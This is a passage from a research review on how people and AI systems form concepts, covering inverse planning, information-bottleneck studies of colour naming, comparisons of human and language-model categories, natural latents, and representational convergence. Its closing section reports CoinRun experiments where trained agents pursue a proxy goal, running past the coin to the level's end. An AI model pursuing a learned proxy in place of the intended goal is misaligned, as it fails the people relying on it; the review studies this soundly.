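If a person's construal shapes what they do, an observer may be able to infer it from their actions. Observers often try to infer values instead, for example with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains a person's behaviour and usually assumes that the person took everything into account. That assumption can mislead an observer who sees someone rush past the vase and break it. The person may have seen the vase and cared little about it (c = 0.05), or may have cared a good deal (c = 0.5) but left it out of the plan. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) gives a similar example in a grid world. A person who does not realise that they can walk through the notches in some blocks may head for a second-best goal, and an observer may conclude that they prefer it.

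Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that the observer knows the rewards and wants to learn what the person tends to overlook. They add a bias H to the value of each construal, with a weight λ for each kind of object, and look for the weights that give the observed behaviour ζ, which begins in state s, the highest probability P(ζ | λ):

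$$\pi_\lambda(C\mid s)\propto e^{\mathrm{VOR}(s,C)+H_\lambda(s,C)},\qquad P(\zeta\mid\lambda)=\sum_C \pi_\lambda(C\mid s)\,P(\zeta\mid C)$$

They tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars because of how the rewards were set. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone, so a bias of up to 50 in either direction can easily decide whether the driver takes the cone into account. Hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points, plus the 100 for reaching the goal. Even a driver strongly inclined to ignore parked cars will therefore notice one that is in the way, and will behave like everyone else.

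Inverse reinforcement learning could not imitate a driver who tended to overlook ice, even when Banerjee and colleagues allowed it to model the driver as enjoying ice. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the imitation mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In a realistic simulator with ten recorded traffic scenes, the new method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each.

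No people took part in these tests. The method also had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of decision-making that had produced the data. It assumes that a driver chooses one construal at the start and keeps it. If people build their construals as they go, as Chen and colleagues propose, those construals would be harder to infer with this method.

### Where the candidates come from

People choose what to represent to suit the task, at least roughly, but they may choose from a lasting stock of objects and concepts that serve many tasks. If so, a person who ignores a vase while hurrying through a room still has the concept of a vase, and can start taking care around it as soon as somebody asks. A robot whose encoder leaves out the vase would first have to learn to represent it.

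The maze experiments are weak evidence for such a stock, because the researchers supplied the candidates. They made each obstacle a separate coloured shape, counted these shapes in their formula, and asked about them one by one in the memory tests. A person who had represented something else, such as "the left side is closed", would have appeared to remember the obstacles on the left.

An older puzzle shows more clearly that people don't use everything they know when they think about a problem. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho describes how Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks in the 1940s, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People often miss this, but accept it at once when they see it. They already knew that a box can be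 tacked to a wall, and left that fact out when thinking about the problem.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, reproduced this kind of rigidity in two studies of 377 and 294 adults, using mazes with notched blocks. In the early mazes the notches were of little use, and people treated each block as solid. They tended to keep doing so in later mazes where the notches were shortcuts. A model with separate penalties for representing details and for switching between simplifications explained both their routes and their reaction times. People can therefore keep dividing up mazes in a way that was useful only in earlier ones, but these studies used a short series of similar problems and don't show that people build a stock of concepts that serves many different tasks.

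People can also represent distinctions that don't show in their behaviour on an easy task. In *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), people judged which of four colours was dominant. The best explanation of their judgements was that they represented only the most likely colour when the task demanded little, but represented probabilities for all four when it demanded the most.

The evidence fits a lasting stock of ingredients at least as well as a lasting stock of ready-made concepts. *Alignment Games* (2026) proposes that people take raw material from what they know and reorganise it for the task at hand. Ho and colleagues mention the category "things to buy for a party", which a person might put together for one occasion. The person would already have its ingredients, such as the ideas of buying and parties. An experimenter could test which kind of stock people keep by teaching two groups to divide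 the same shapes in different ways, then checking whether the difference carries over to an unrelated task.

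## Human categories compared with those of language models

A community's concepts last longer in its words than in any single plan. A person crossing a room may ignore a vase for a minute, but the word "vase" stays in the language, and other speakers use it to sort the same objects. Researchers can therefore measure how well a whole vocabulary compresses the things people talk about, and apply similar measures to the categories inside a language model.

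### Compressing for a target

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, is a form of rate-distortion theory in which the loss is lost information about a chosen target. Let X be the input, Y the target and Z the category that the learner stores. The learner chooses the probabilities q(z|x) of storing each category so as to solve

$$\min_{q(z\mid x)}\; I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

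The first term measures how many bits the category keeps about the input, and the second measures how many it gives about the target. The factor β sets how many bits of storage one bit about the target is worth. A category can't carry more information about the target than about the input, so if β is 1 or less, the learner can do no better than put everything into a single category.

The example uses a tomato, a banana, a red fire engine and a yellow taxi, all equally common. The table shows the value of the objective for β = 2; lower values are better.

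| Categories | Bits kept | Target: is it food? | Target: what colour is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Food, vehicles | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red things, yellow things | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| All four separate | 2 | 0 | 0 |

How a learner should group the same objects depends on what it has to predict. It should group a tomato with a banana if it has to predict what is edible, and with a fire engine if it has to predict colour.

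### Colour words near the efficient limit

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, applied the bottleneck to colour naming in English and in the 110 languages of the World Color Survey, which asked speakers from non-industrialised societies to name 330 colour chips. In their model, the speaker's thought of a colour is a fuzzy patch around a chip's position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The speaker says a word, and the listener infers which colours the speaker probably means. A vocabulary's complexity is the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's thought, and its accuracy is the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour.

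For each value of β, a program searched for the best possible naming system. These systems trace a curve of the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. All 111 languages lay close to the curve. Efficiency loss is the gap between a language's score and the best possible score, divided by β. It averaged 0.18 bits, excluding 15 languages with too few responses for some chips. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, which means accuracy carries only slightly more weight than simplicity in these languages.

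The loss of 0.18 can be compared with the average of 0.33 for 1,800 artificial vocabularies that Zaslavsky and colleagues built from random blobs in colour space. The comparison suggests that it is not very hard for an orderly vocabulary to come fairly near the limit. A stricter control created 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories together around the colour wheel. Of the real languages, 93% did better than all of their variants.

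The theory also wrongly predicts that languages with very few colour words should have a prominent yellow category, but the ones in the survey have mainly black, white and red.

### What people need to talk about

The efficient categories also depend on how often people need to mention each colour. Suppose a language has two words for yellow, green and blue, which are equally spaced along a line, one unit apart. The error is the squared distance between a colour and the centre of its category, averaged over all mentions. If people mention yellow 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the error is 0.10 when green and blue share a word and 0.15 when yellow and green do, so green and blue should share one. If people mention blue most, yellow and green should share a word instead.

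Nobody had measured these needs across the survey's languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed that all languages have the same needs, and inferred them from the naming data. For each language they calculated how often each colour would have to come up for its words to convey as much information as possible, and then averaged the results. They tested the theory on languages they had left out of the average, and also tried two other assumptions:

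| Assumed needs | Efficiency loss | Difference between real and ideal categories |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from naming data | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Equal for all chips | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Based on the colours of foreground objects in photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The last column is 0 if two naming systems are equivalent and 1 if they are unrelated. Languages stay close to the limit under all three assumptions, but the theory predicts their actual categories much better when the needs come from naming data. (The random blobs differed from their own ideal counterparts by 0.39, even with the inferred needs.)

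Other conclusions also depend on the assumed communicative needs. Edward Gibson and colleagues found that languages describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and argued that this is because people need to talk about warm-coloured objects more. In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues showed that artificial vocabularies based only on distances in colour space have a similar bias. When they used needs inferred from the naming data, warm and cool colours no longer differed clearly in precision.

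### Birds, furniture and word embeddings

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the categories of people and language models. The human data come from three classic experiments, published between 1973 and 1978, in which people rated how well an item fits a category, such as how well a chair fits the category of furniture. Together, the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

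The comparison covered more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, including BERT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It also covered Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn from which words occur near each other. It used embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, so it excluded models whose internals are not public, such as GPT-5 and Claude.

A program sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, to measure how well the clusters and categories agreed on membership. Agreement was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as recent models. Words for fruit tend to occur near the same other words, which may be enough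 to group apples with pears.

Agreement on typicality was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". The rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

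They conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their inner structure. The second claim goes beyond the evidence. The main typicality test measured distances between the embeddings that a model looks up for words before it processes any context. A model could represent which birds are typical in later layers, in a form that the distance between two words does not reveal. Correlations with human typicality judgments were even weaker at the layers that sorted items best, but that test also relied on distance. Asking the models which birds are typical would test whether they can use the distinction.

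### Inefficient for what purpose?

Shani and colleagues then compared how well people and models balance compression against meaning. They had no external target like the colours in the naming studies, so they measured lost meaning by how widely a category's members are spread out in the model's embedding space. For items X sorted into categories C, with e for an item's embedding and ē for the average embedding in its category, the score is

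$$\mathcal L=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

Shani and colleagues set β to 1. Clusters of the models' embeddings then got lower (better) scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. They argue that models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

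However, the clusters had a large advantage, because k-means, the program that made them, works by reducing the spread that the second term measures. For example, the tomato, banana, fire engine and taxi could be at the corners of a rectangle, with food and vehicles 1 unit apart and red and yellow 2 units apart. K-means would find the two colour groups, which score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Sorting them into food and vehicles scores 1 + 1 = 2, so a person who sorts them that way appears inefficient. Swapping the two distances would swap the scores.

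The result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's embedding space, but not that people compress badly for their own purposes. Fruit is a useful category for somebody deciding what to eat or where to shop, and the score does not measure that usefulness. Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories serve purposes such as causal reasoning, which the score also leaves out.

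Their evidence for this explanation is weak. They found no reliable link between a model's score and its results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That suggests the score predicts a model's abilities poorly, but it doesn't show that people gain flexibility from categories that score badly. A direct test would give people tighter categories and see whether they reason worse.

The colour and object studies seem to disagree about whether human categories are efficient mostly because they measure efficiency differently. Colour words appear efficient when researchers judge them by human colour vision and by needs inferred from human naming, while object categories appear inefficient when judged by distances inside a language model.

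### Training as lossy compression

A language model's own target is the text that comes next. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, measured how much information a model's activations carry about the text before a given point (complexity) and the text after it (expressivity). Because exact measurement is impossible at this scale, they compared the direction of each activation with a set of random directions, which gives a rough distribution whose entropy they could calculate, and averaged over layers. They used 10,000 text samples from a web crawl.

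In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, a family of open models, information about the following text rose first during training. Then, as the model's predictions improved more slowly, information about the preceding text fell. The 32-billion version showed the same pattern. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but then slowly moved away from efficient compression, perhaps because it was too small for such varied data.

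Conklin and colleagues define optimality as expressivity divided by complexity, so a model scores 1 if everything it keeps about the past helps predict the future. They compared this and other measures with 47 open models' average scores on six benchmarks.

| What the activations contain | Rank correlation with benchmark results |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
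| Optimality, the second divided by the first | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

The claim that models come close to optimal compression needs some caution, because the limit in this study is the line where complexity equals expressivity, which Conklin and colleagues acknowledge is looser than the true bottleneck. Also, if every stretch of text in the sample occurred only once, the estimates of complexity and expressivity would be equal and optimality would be 1, whatever the model had learned. Most stretches of three or four tokens are much rarer than single tokens, so their rarity could partly explain why models come close to the limit at those lengths. It doesn't explain the changes during training, because the sample stayed the same.

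The last row of the table matters most for human categories. Optimality predicted how well models did in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. It did not predict how well they followed instructions, but preference information did. In two model families, training after the main phase could also increase preference information with little change in complexity. As with the fruit and the vehicles, a learner can use about the same number of bits for different distinctions.

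### Do mistakes follow human hierarchies?

Categories also form hierarchies, and a learner's mistakes give some evidence about which hierarchy it uses. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) starts with a hierarchy written by people, such as one in which roses and tulips are flowers, and adds up the probabilities that a model gives to the specific answers under each broader concept. If a classifier splits its probability equally between a tomato and a banana, it has one bit of uncertainty about the object but none about whether it is food. If it splits its probability between a tomato and a fire engine, the uncertainty remains at the broader level. One of the paper's measures, abstraction match, is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when moving from specific answers to broader concepts.

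In a test on an image classifier with 100 classes, most of the mistakes did not follow the human hierarchy. The classifier tended to confuse things that look alike, for example in colour, while the hierarchy groups them by biology and use. This is to be expected from the usual training for such classifiers, which penalises mistaking a rose for a tulip, another flower, as much as mistaking it for something unrelated.

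Boggust and colleagues matched language models' tokens to WordNet, a large database that arranges English words from specific to general. Researchers could then use thousands of words, instead of a few synonyms, to examine how specific a model's preferred words were and which unrelated words it confused. The method uses only a model's outputs, so it can't show whether the model has a separate internal representation of a broader concept.

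Human hierarchies also have faults. Four medical experts used the method to examine diagnoses recorded in a hospital data set and found that the diagnoses did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some mismatches pointed to known problems in the classification, some of which the organization has recently fixed. A model's departure from a written hierarchy may therefore be a mistake or a better way to divide up the subject.

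### Choosing the target independently

Any set of categories is perfectly efficient for some target, because the category labels themselves can be the target. Calling human categories efficient is therefore informative only if the target and the needs are specified independently of those categories.

Colour comes closest to meeting this condition, because CIELAB models human colour vision rather than how people use colour words. Even when Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed that speakers need to refer to every colour chip equally often, 98% of languages did better than all the shifted variants of themselves. Compression and colour vision together therefore predict roughly how categories should line up with colour space. But artificial networks can also come close to the limit. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues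 (2021) found that networks playing a colour-discrimination game developed vocabularies with a similar balance of accuracy and complexity.

Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) made the strongest attempt to predict the categories themselves, in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*. For each of 130 languages, they inferred how often speakers need to refer to each colour, using only the chips that speakers had picked as the best example of each colour word. They then predicted which word speakers would use for every chip, and checked the predictions against a separate naming task for 110 of the languages. For 84% of these, the inferred needs gave significantly better predictions than assuming equal need for every colour.

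This is a real prediction, since the method never used the naming data, but it is not fully independent, because the best example of "red" already indicates roughly where the category lies. The inferred needs also varied widely. Averaged across languages, people needed to mention some colours, such as bright yellows and reds, up to 36 times as often as others. A typical language differed from this average almost as much as the average differed from equal needs, which casts doubt on the earlier assumption that all languages share the same needs. Recording how often people in each community mention each colour would settle much of this.

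Objects are harder to model than colours because they have no agreed space like CIELAB and people use them for many purposes. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the colour theory to objects and reproduced some aspects of how animal names form a hierarchy. So far, efficient compression predicts human categories only after researchers specify what people need to tell apart. Even for colour, they have had to infer part of that from how people use colour words.

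## Natural latents and the claim that different minds share concepts

Compression predicts people's colour words only after somebody has specified what people need to tell apart. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the physical world supplies much of that specification. A sled contains far more atoms than anyone could track, yet its position and speed are almost all you need to know to stay out of its way. The jostling of a single atom affects its neighbours, but noise hides its effects farther away. Learners with quite different goals may therefore form the same short summary of the sled, because they can predict the effects of little else about it.

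This is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, in which Wentworth set out a plan of research, divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human-compatibility:** these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

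Few people would dispute some version of abstractability, since engineers design circuits without tracking electrons. But the world might have so many good summaries that different learners pick different ones. Machines might also agree with one another on distinctions that people don't make, such as the sweater texture that helps an image classifier.

### Two conditions on a latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents that make the same predictions must also share a variable. Suppose two cameras film a room from opposite corners, producing feeds X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob each have a model that explains both feeds with a latent variable Λ, something that neither camera records directly, such as what is in the room.

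A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which requires the feeds to be independent once the latent is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which requires that either feed alone is enough to work out the latent:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

If the vase's condition is the only thing both cameras capture, then "whole or broken" is a natural latent. Either feed reveals it, and it accounts for everything the feeds have in common. Bob might use a larger latent that also records the dust on the first lens. His latent still mediates, but it isn't redundant, because the second feed doesn't show that dust. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A thermometer in any sizeable region gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, distant regions carry almost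 no further information about each other.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so each condition has an error measured in bits:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}},\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_j)\le\epsilon_{\text{red}}\ \text{ for each } j$$

The mediation error is how much information the feeds still carry about each other once we know the latent. The redundancy error is how much uncertainty about the latent remains after we watch one feed.

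### Why Bob's latent must contain Alice's

Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything the two cameras might show, and both their latents mediate between the cameras. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough for the following reason. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, the two feeds are independent, so anything computed from the first is independent of anything computed from the second. But Alice's latent can be computed from either feed, and the two results always match. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

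In the approximate case the errors add up. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε_med and Alice's has redundancy error ε_red, then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\;\le\;I(\Lambda^A;X_1\mid\Lambda^B)+\epsilon_{\text{red}}\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^B)+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The first step holds because knowing the first feed leaves at most ε_red of uncertainty about Alice's latent. The next step replaces Alice's latent with the second feed. This adds only another ε_red to the bound, because she can nearly compute her latent from that feed.

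For the converse, suppose Bob uses the entire first feed as his latent. It mediates trivially, since someone who already knows the first feed learns nothing more about the second by seeing the first again. Alice's guarantee covers this choice only if her latent is a function of the first feed alone. Bob could also choose the second feed, so her latent must also be a function of the second feed alone. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

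Bob's latent must contain all the information in Alice's, but it may contain much more. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the coin is nearly fair, the share of heads in either batch gives the bias to within about √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.016.

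The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. But neither batch reveals it exactly, and the two estimates typically differ by about 0.02. So the example uses a cruder variable, the median flip, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. With a bias of 0.7, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads. They are likely to disagree only if the bias is within a few hundredths of one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about the majority in the first. By the theorem, any latent that mediates exactly can leave at most about 0.12 bits of doubt about it. (The bias itself leaves about 0.04.)

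The majority is not a natural latent, however, because it explains only a small part of what the batches have in common, which comes to about 3.9 bits. Recording more about the first batch explains more of the agreement, but the extra detail is harder to recover from the second batch:

| What the latent records about the first batch | Size in bits | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
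| Whether heads or tails won | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| The share of heads, to the nearest tenth below | 3.3 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| The exact number of heads | 10.0 | 6.1 | 0 |

No row has both errors close to zero, so even this textbook case is natural only in a loose sense. In an earlier version of the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell required only that leaving out one part loses little information about the latent. The bias meets that standard fairly well, since the second batch adds only about half a bit of information about the bias once the first is known.

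### Which parts?

Whether the coin's bias counts as a natural latent also depends on how the flips are grouped. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* contrasts a bucket of water, where a thermometer works in any one part, with rolls of a biased die, where 999 rolls tell you about as much as 1,000 but a single roll tells you very little. You can estimate the bias from each part only if each part contains many rolls.

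Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who wrote a long review of Wentworth's earlier work, objected that every definition of a natural abstraction depends on how we divide up the system. For example, two particles might have a midpoint that varies widely and a gap that varies a little, independently of the midpoint. Physicists describe such a system either by the two positions or by the midpoint and the gap. Knowing one position nearly determines the other, but the midpoint and the gap share no information.

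Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours some divisions, because nothing in nature mixes the states of distant places, and that re-describing a single place changes nothing. Jenner was not persuaded, since the midpoint and the gap seem a reasonable description. The 2025 theorem does not settle this disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts.

For the vase, the choice of parts matters. A coin-sized patch of porcelain looks the same on a whole vase as on a large shard, so "the vase is whole" cannot be recovered from small patches of one image. It can be recovered from each of two cameras, or at each of two moments an hour apart if nobody breaks or mends the vase in between. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever something persists like this while the rest gets scrambled. Wentworth has accepted that requiring every small part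 to reveal the latent is too strict for most everyday concepts, and what should replace that requirement is an open problem.

A second difficulty is that a natural latent may not be divided into human concepts. The natural latent over two camera feeds contains everything that both cameras reveal, including the vase, the sofa and the time of day. The theorem determines this bundle up to relabelling, but it doesn't divide the bundle into "vase" and "sofa". Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will admit a very large number of natural abstractions. The ones a mind attends to would then depend on its design, training and goals. The maze experiments found roughly this in people, who attended to different obstacles depending on the route.

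### Infinitely many windows and noisy cameras

Soares's more basic complaint about Wentworth's earlier theorems was that the one he examined most closely held only for an infinite collection of variables, while there are only finitely many windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same point about limits, and Wentworth agreed. The 2025 theorem largely answers this complaint because it needs only two observations and gives an explicit bound on the error.

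Exact natural latents are extremely fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects the two conditions for a natural latent to older quantities in information theory. One, due to Gács and Körner, is the most information that each observer can extract alone while being certain that the other would extract the same. The other, due to Wyner, is the size of the smallest latent that makes the observations independent. An exact natural latent exists only when these quantities are equal, and according to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), one per cent of noise is enough to destroy this equality.

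In the vase example, suppose each camera reports only "whole" or "broken", each equally often. If the reports always match, they share one bit by both the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures. If they disagree one time in a hundred, only a constant can be computed with certainty from each report separately, so the Gács–Körner quantity drops from 1 bit to 0, while Wyner's falls only to about 0.99 bits. But if Alice uses the first camera's report as her latent, it mediates exactly, and the second camera's report leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The approximate theory therefore works well here, although the exact theory is not useful.

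Soares also argued that the hard part is explaining why small summaries exist at all, and that one of Wentworth's theorems assumed that one exists. Wentworth conceded this was a large gap. *Natural Latents* describes what follows if a good latent exists, but does not explain why the world would contain so many.

### Agents that don't make the same predictions

The premise that matters most for trained systems is that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of what they might observe. A learner trained to predict its observations gets closer to this as it improves. A learner trained only for value, like MuZero, has no such reason to. However natural "whole or broken" may be for the person who owns the vase, the theorem gives no assurance that such a learner's latents contain it. (Two learners trained on the same tasks may still share distinctions, but relative to those tasks.)

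Two good predictors never agree exactly, and near-agreement is not always enough for their natural latents to match. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel takes in a message of a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that it is faulty and its output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within a billionth of a bit.

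Fifty bits is small next to a million, but Alice and Bob are not close to agreeing in any ordinary sense, and one message through the channel would settle their dispute. The example is more worrying when applied to a person and an AI system that has seen evidence the person has not, because a little evidence can completely change which latents are natural. Constructing the latents by redrawing each part of the system from its probabilities given the rest partly fixes the problem. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the messages differs by only about 100 bits on average. The fix extends to other cases with a weaker bound, which gets worse as the number of variables grows.

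A latent that is shared in this sense can also be hard to find. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the output contains all the information in the input. Wentworth agreed that his results ignored how a mind encodes its abstractions. So Bob's latent could determine whether the vase is whole, even if Alice had no practical way to work that out from the latent.

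### Do trained networks converge?

Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that Wentworth had run no major tests almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis. He answered that he was trying to reach the right theory quickly and ran experiments when they helped. Most of the evidence has come from other researchers, who compare networks without referring to natural latents.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes the best-known claim, that as networks grow more capable, they approach a single statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Much of the evidence came from pictures with captions. The paper compared each picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, and counted how many the two lists had in common. The overlap was greater for larger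 models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size alone can raise such scores. Some measures compare all the distances in two networks at once, and even unrelated networks score above zero on them. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Neighbour overlap has a chance score of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, whatever the size of the network. Depth can inflate both kinds of measure, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

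To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Models still matched on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found something similar across 204 pairs of models. The match between models weakened and the advantage of larger models faded as the test required closer agreement on how similar two inputs are.

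In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they test claims of different strength. If two models agree on every distance, they must also agree on every neighbour, but not the other way round. The 2024 hypothesis was the strongest of these claims, but the evidence offered for it came from one of the weakest tests.

| What two models must agree on | Findings so far |
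|---|---|
| Which inputs are nearest to each other | Agreement survives correction for chance and grows with model size |
| How similar those neighbours are | Agreement is weaker, and the effect of size fades as the test gets stricter |
| All distances at once | The effect of size vanishes or persists, depending on how the layers are chosen |

The last row is why global convergence remains an open question. For the LLaMA-1 language models, Shi and colleagues found that correcting the best score over all layers changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its sign after correction. The correction may therefore have removed a real effect.

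They also reexamined *Back into Plato's Cave*, a study in which the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours fell sharply on larger sets of inputs. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a spaniel might be assorted dogs. In a huge one, they would all be spaniels in much the same pose, and two models can both group dogs together yet differ on which of those spaniels are nearest. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

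That modestly supports human-compatibility, since words like "dog" mark coarse groups. But the captions bias the test, because people wrote them about what people notice in pictures. The comparison can therefore hardly detect a distinction that vision models share but nobody mentions.

### The same data or the same world?

Networks may also agree because they learned from the same kinds of human-made data. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay critical of all these hypotheses, argues that photographs, text and code record the world at a human scale, through human instruments and theories. On this view, models converge on the statistics of that record, and a system trained on data from other sources might learn different representations.

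*Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this experimentally for a narrow case. It found that very different kinds of language model represent numbers in a similar way, using patterns that repeat at regular intervals. It attributed the similarity to influences the models share, from their training text and from how a program splits numbers into symbols. When models learned three-digit addition with each number as a single symbol, they lacked the constraint that splitting imposes, and the result depended on the training algorithm and the random starting point.

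Evidence from the natural sciences points the other way. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in design, training task and input format. The models' representations were significantly aligned, and they became more alike as the models improved. This weakens the objection, because the molecules had no human captions and so shared human culture is a poor explanation for the alignment. It doesn't remove the objection, because shared scientific data is a better explanation, and chemists and physicists chose which structures to study and how to describe them.

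Some critics accept that different minds' concepts converge and doubt only that this is inevitable. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares it to the evolution of sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which came to look alike because they faced similar pressures in similar environments. Concepts would converge in the same way, and could diverge if a system's design or training changed. *Abstractions Are Not Natural* likewise argues that two systems need similar data and similar pressures to form the same abstractions. It concedes that a man who lacked the concept of a laptop because he had never seen one would not be evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, but he would be if he moved to the city, programmed on one for ten hours a day and still lacked the concept.

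This weaker hypothesis fits the present evidence better. The networks in these comparisons mostly learned to predict or label data, so they differ far more in design and size than in what they were trained to do. A sharper test would train two learners in the same house with the same cameras, one to predict what it sees and the other only to deliver parcels, and then check whether both can tell a whole vase from a broken one.

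## Rewards that leave out something people value

A robot trained only to deliver parcels could lose track of a vase because its reward never depends on the vase. In one video game experiment, agents ignored even the object that earned them their reward.

### The coin and the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

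Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its goal does not. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it by chance, so they also measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so it may have influenced them somewhat. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

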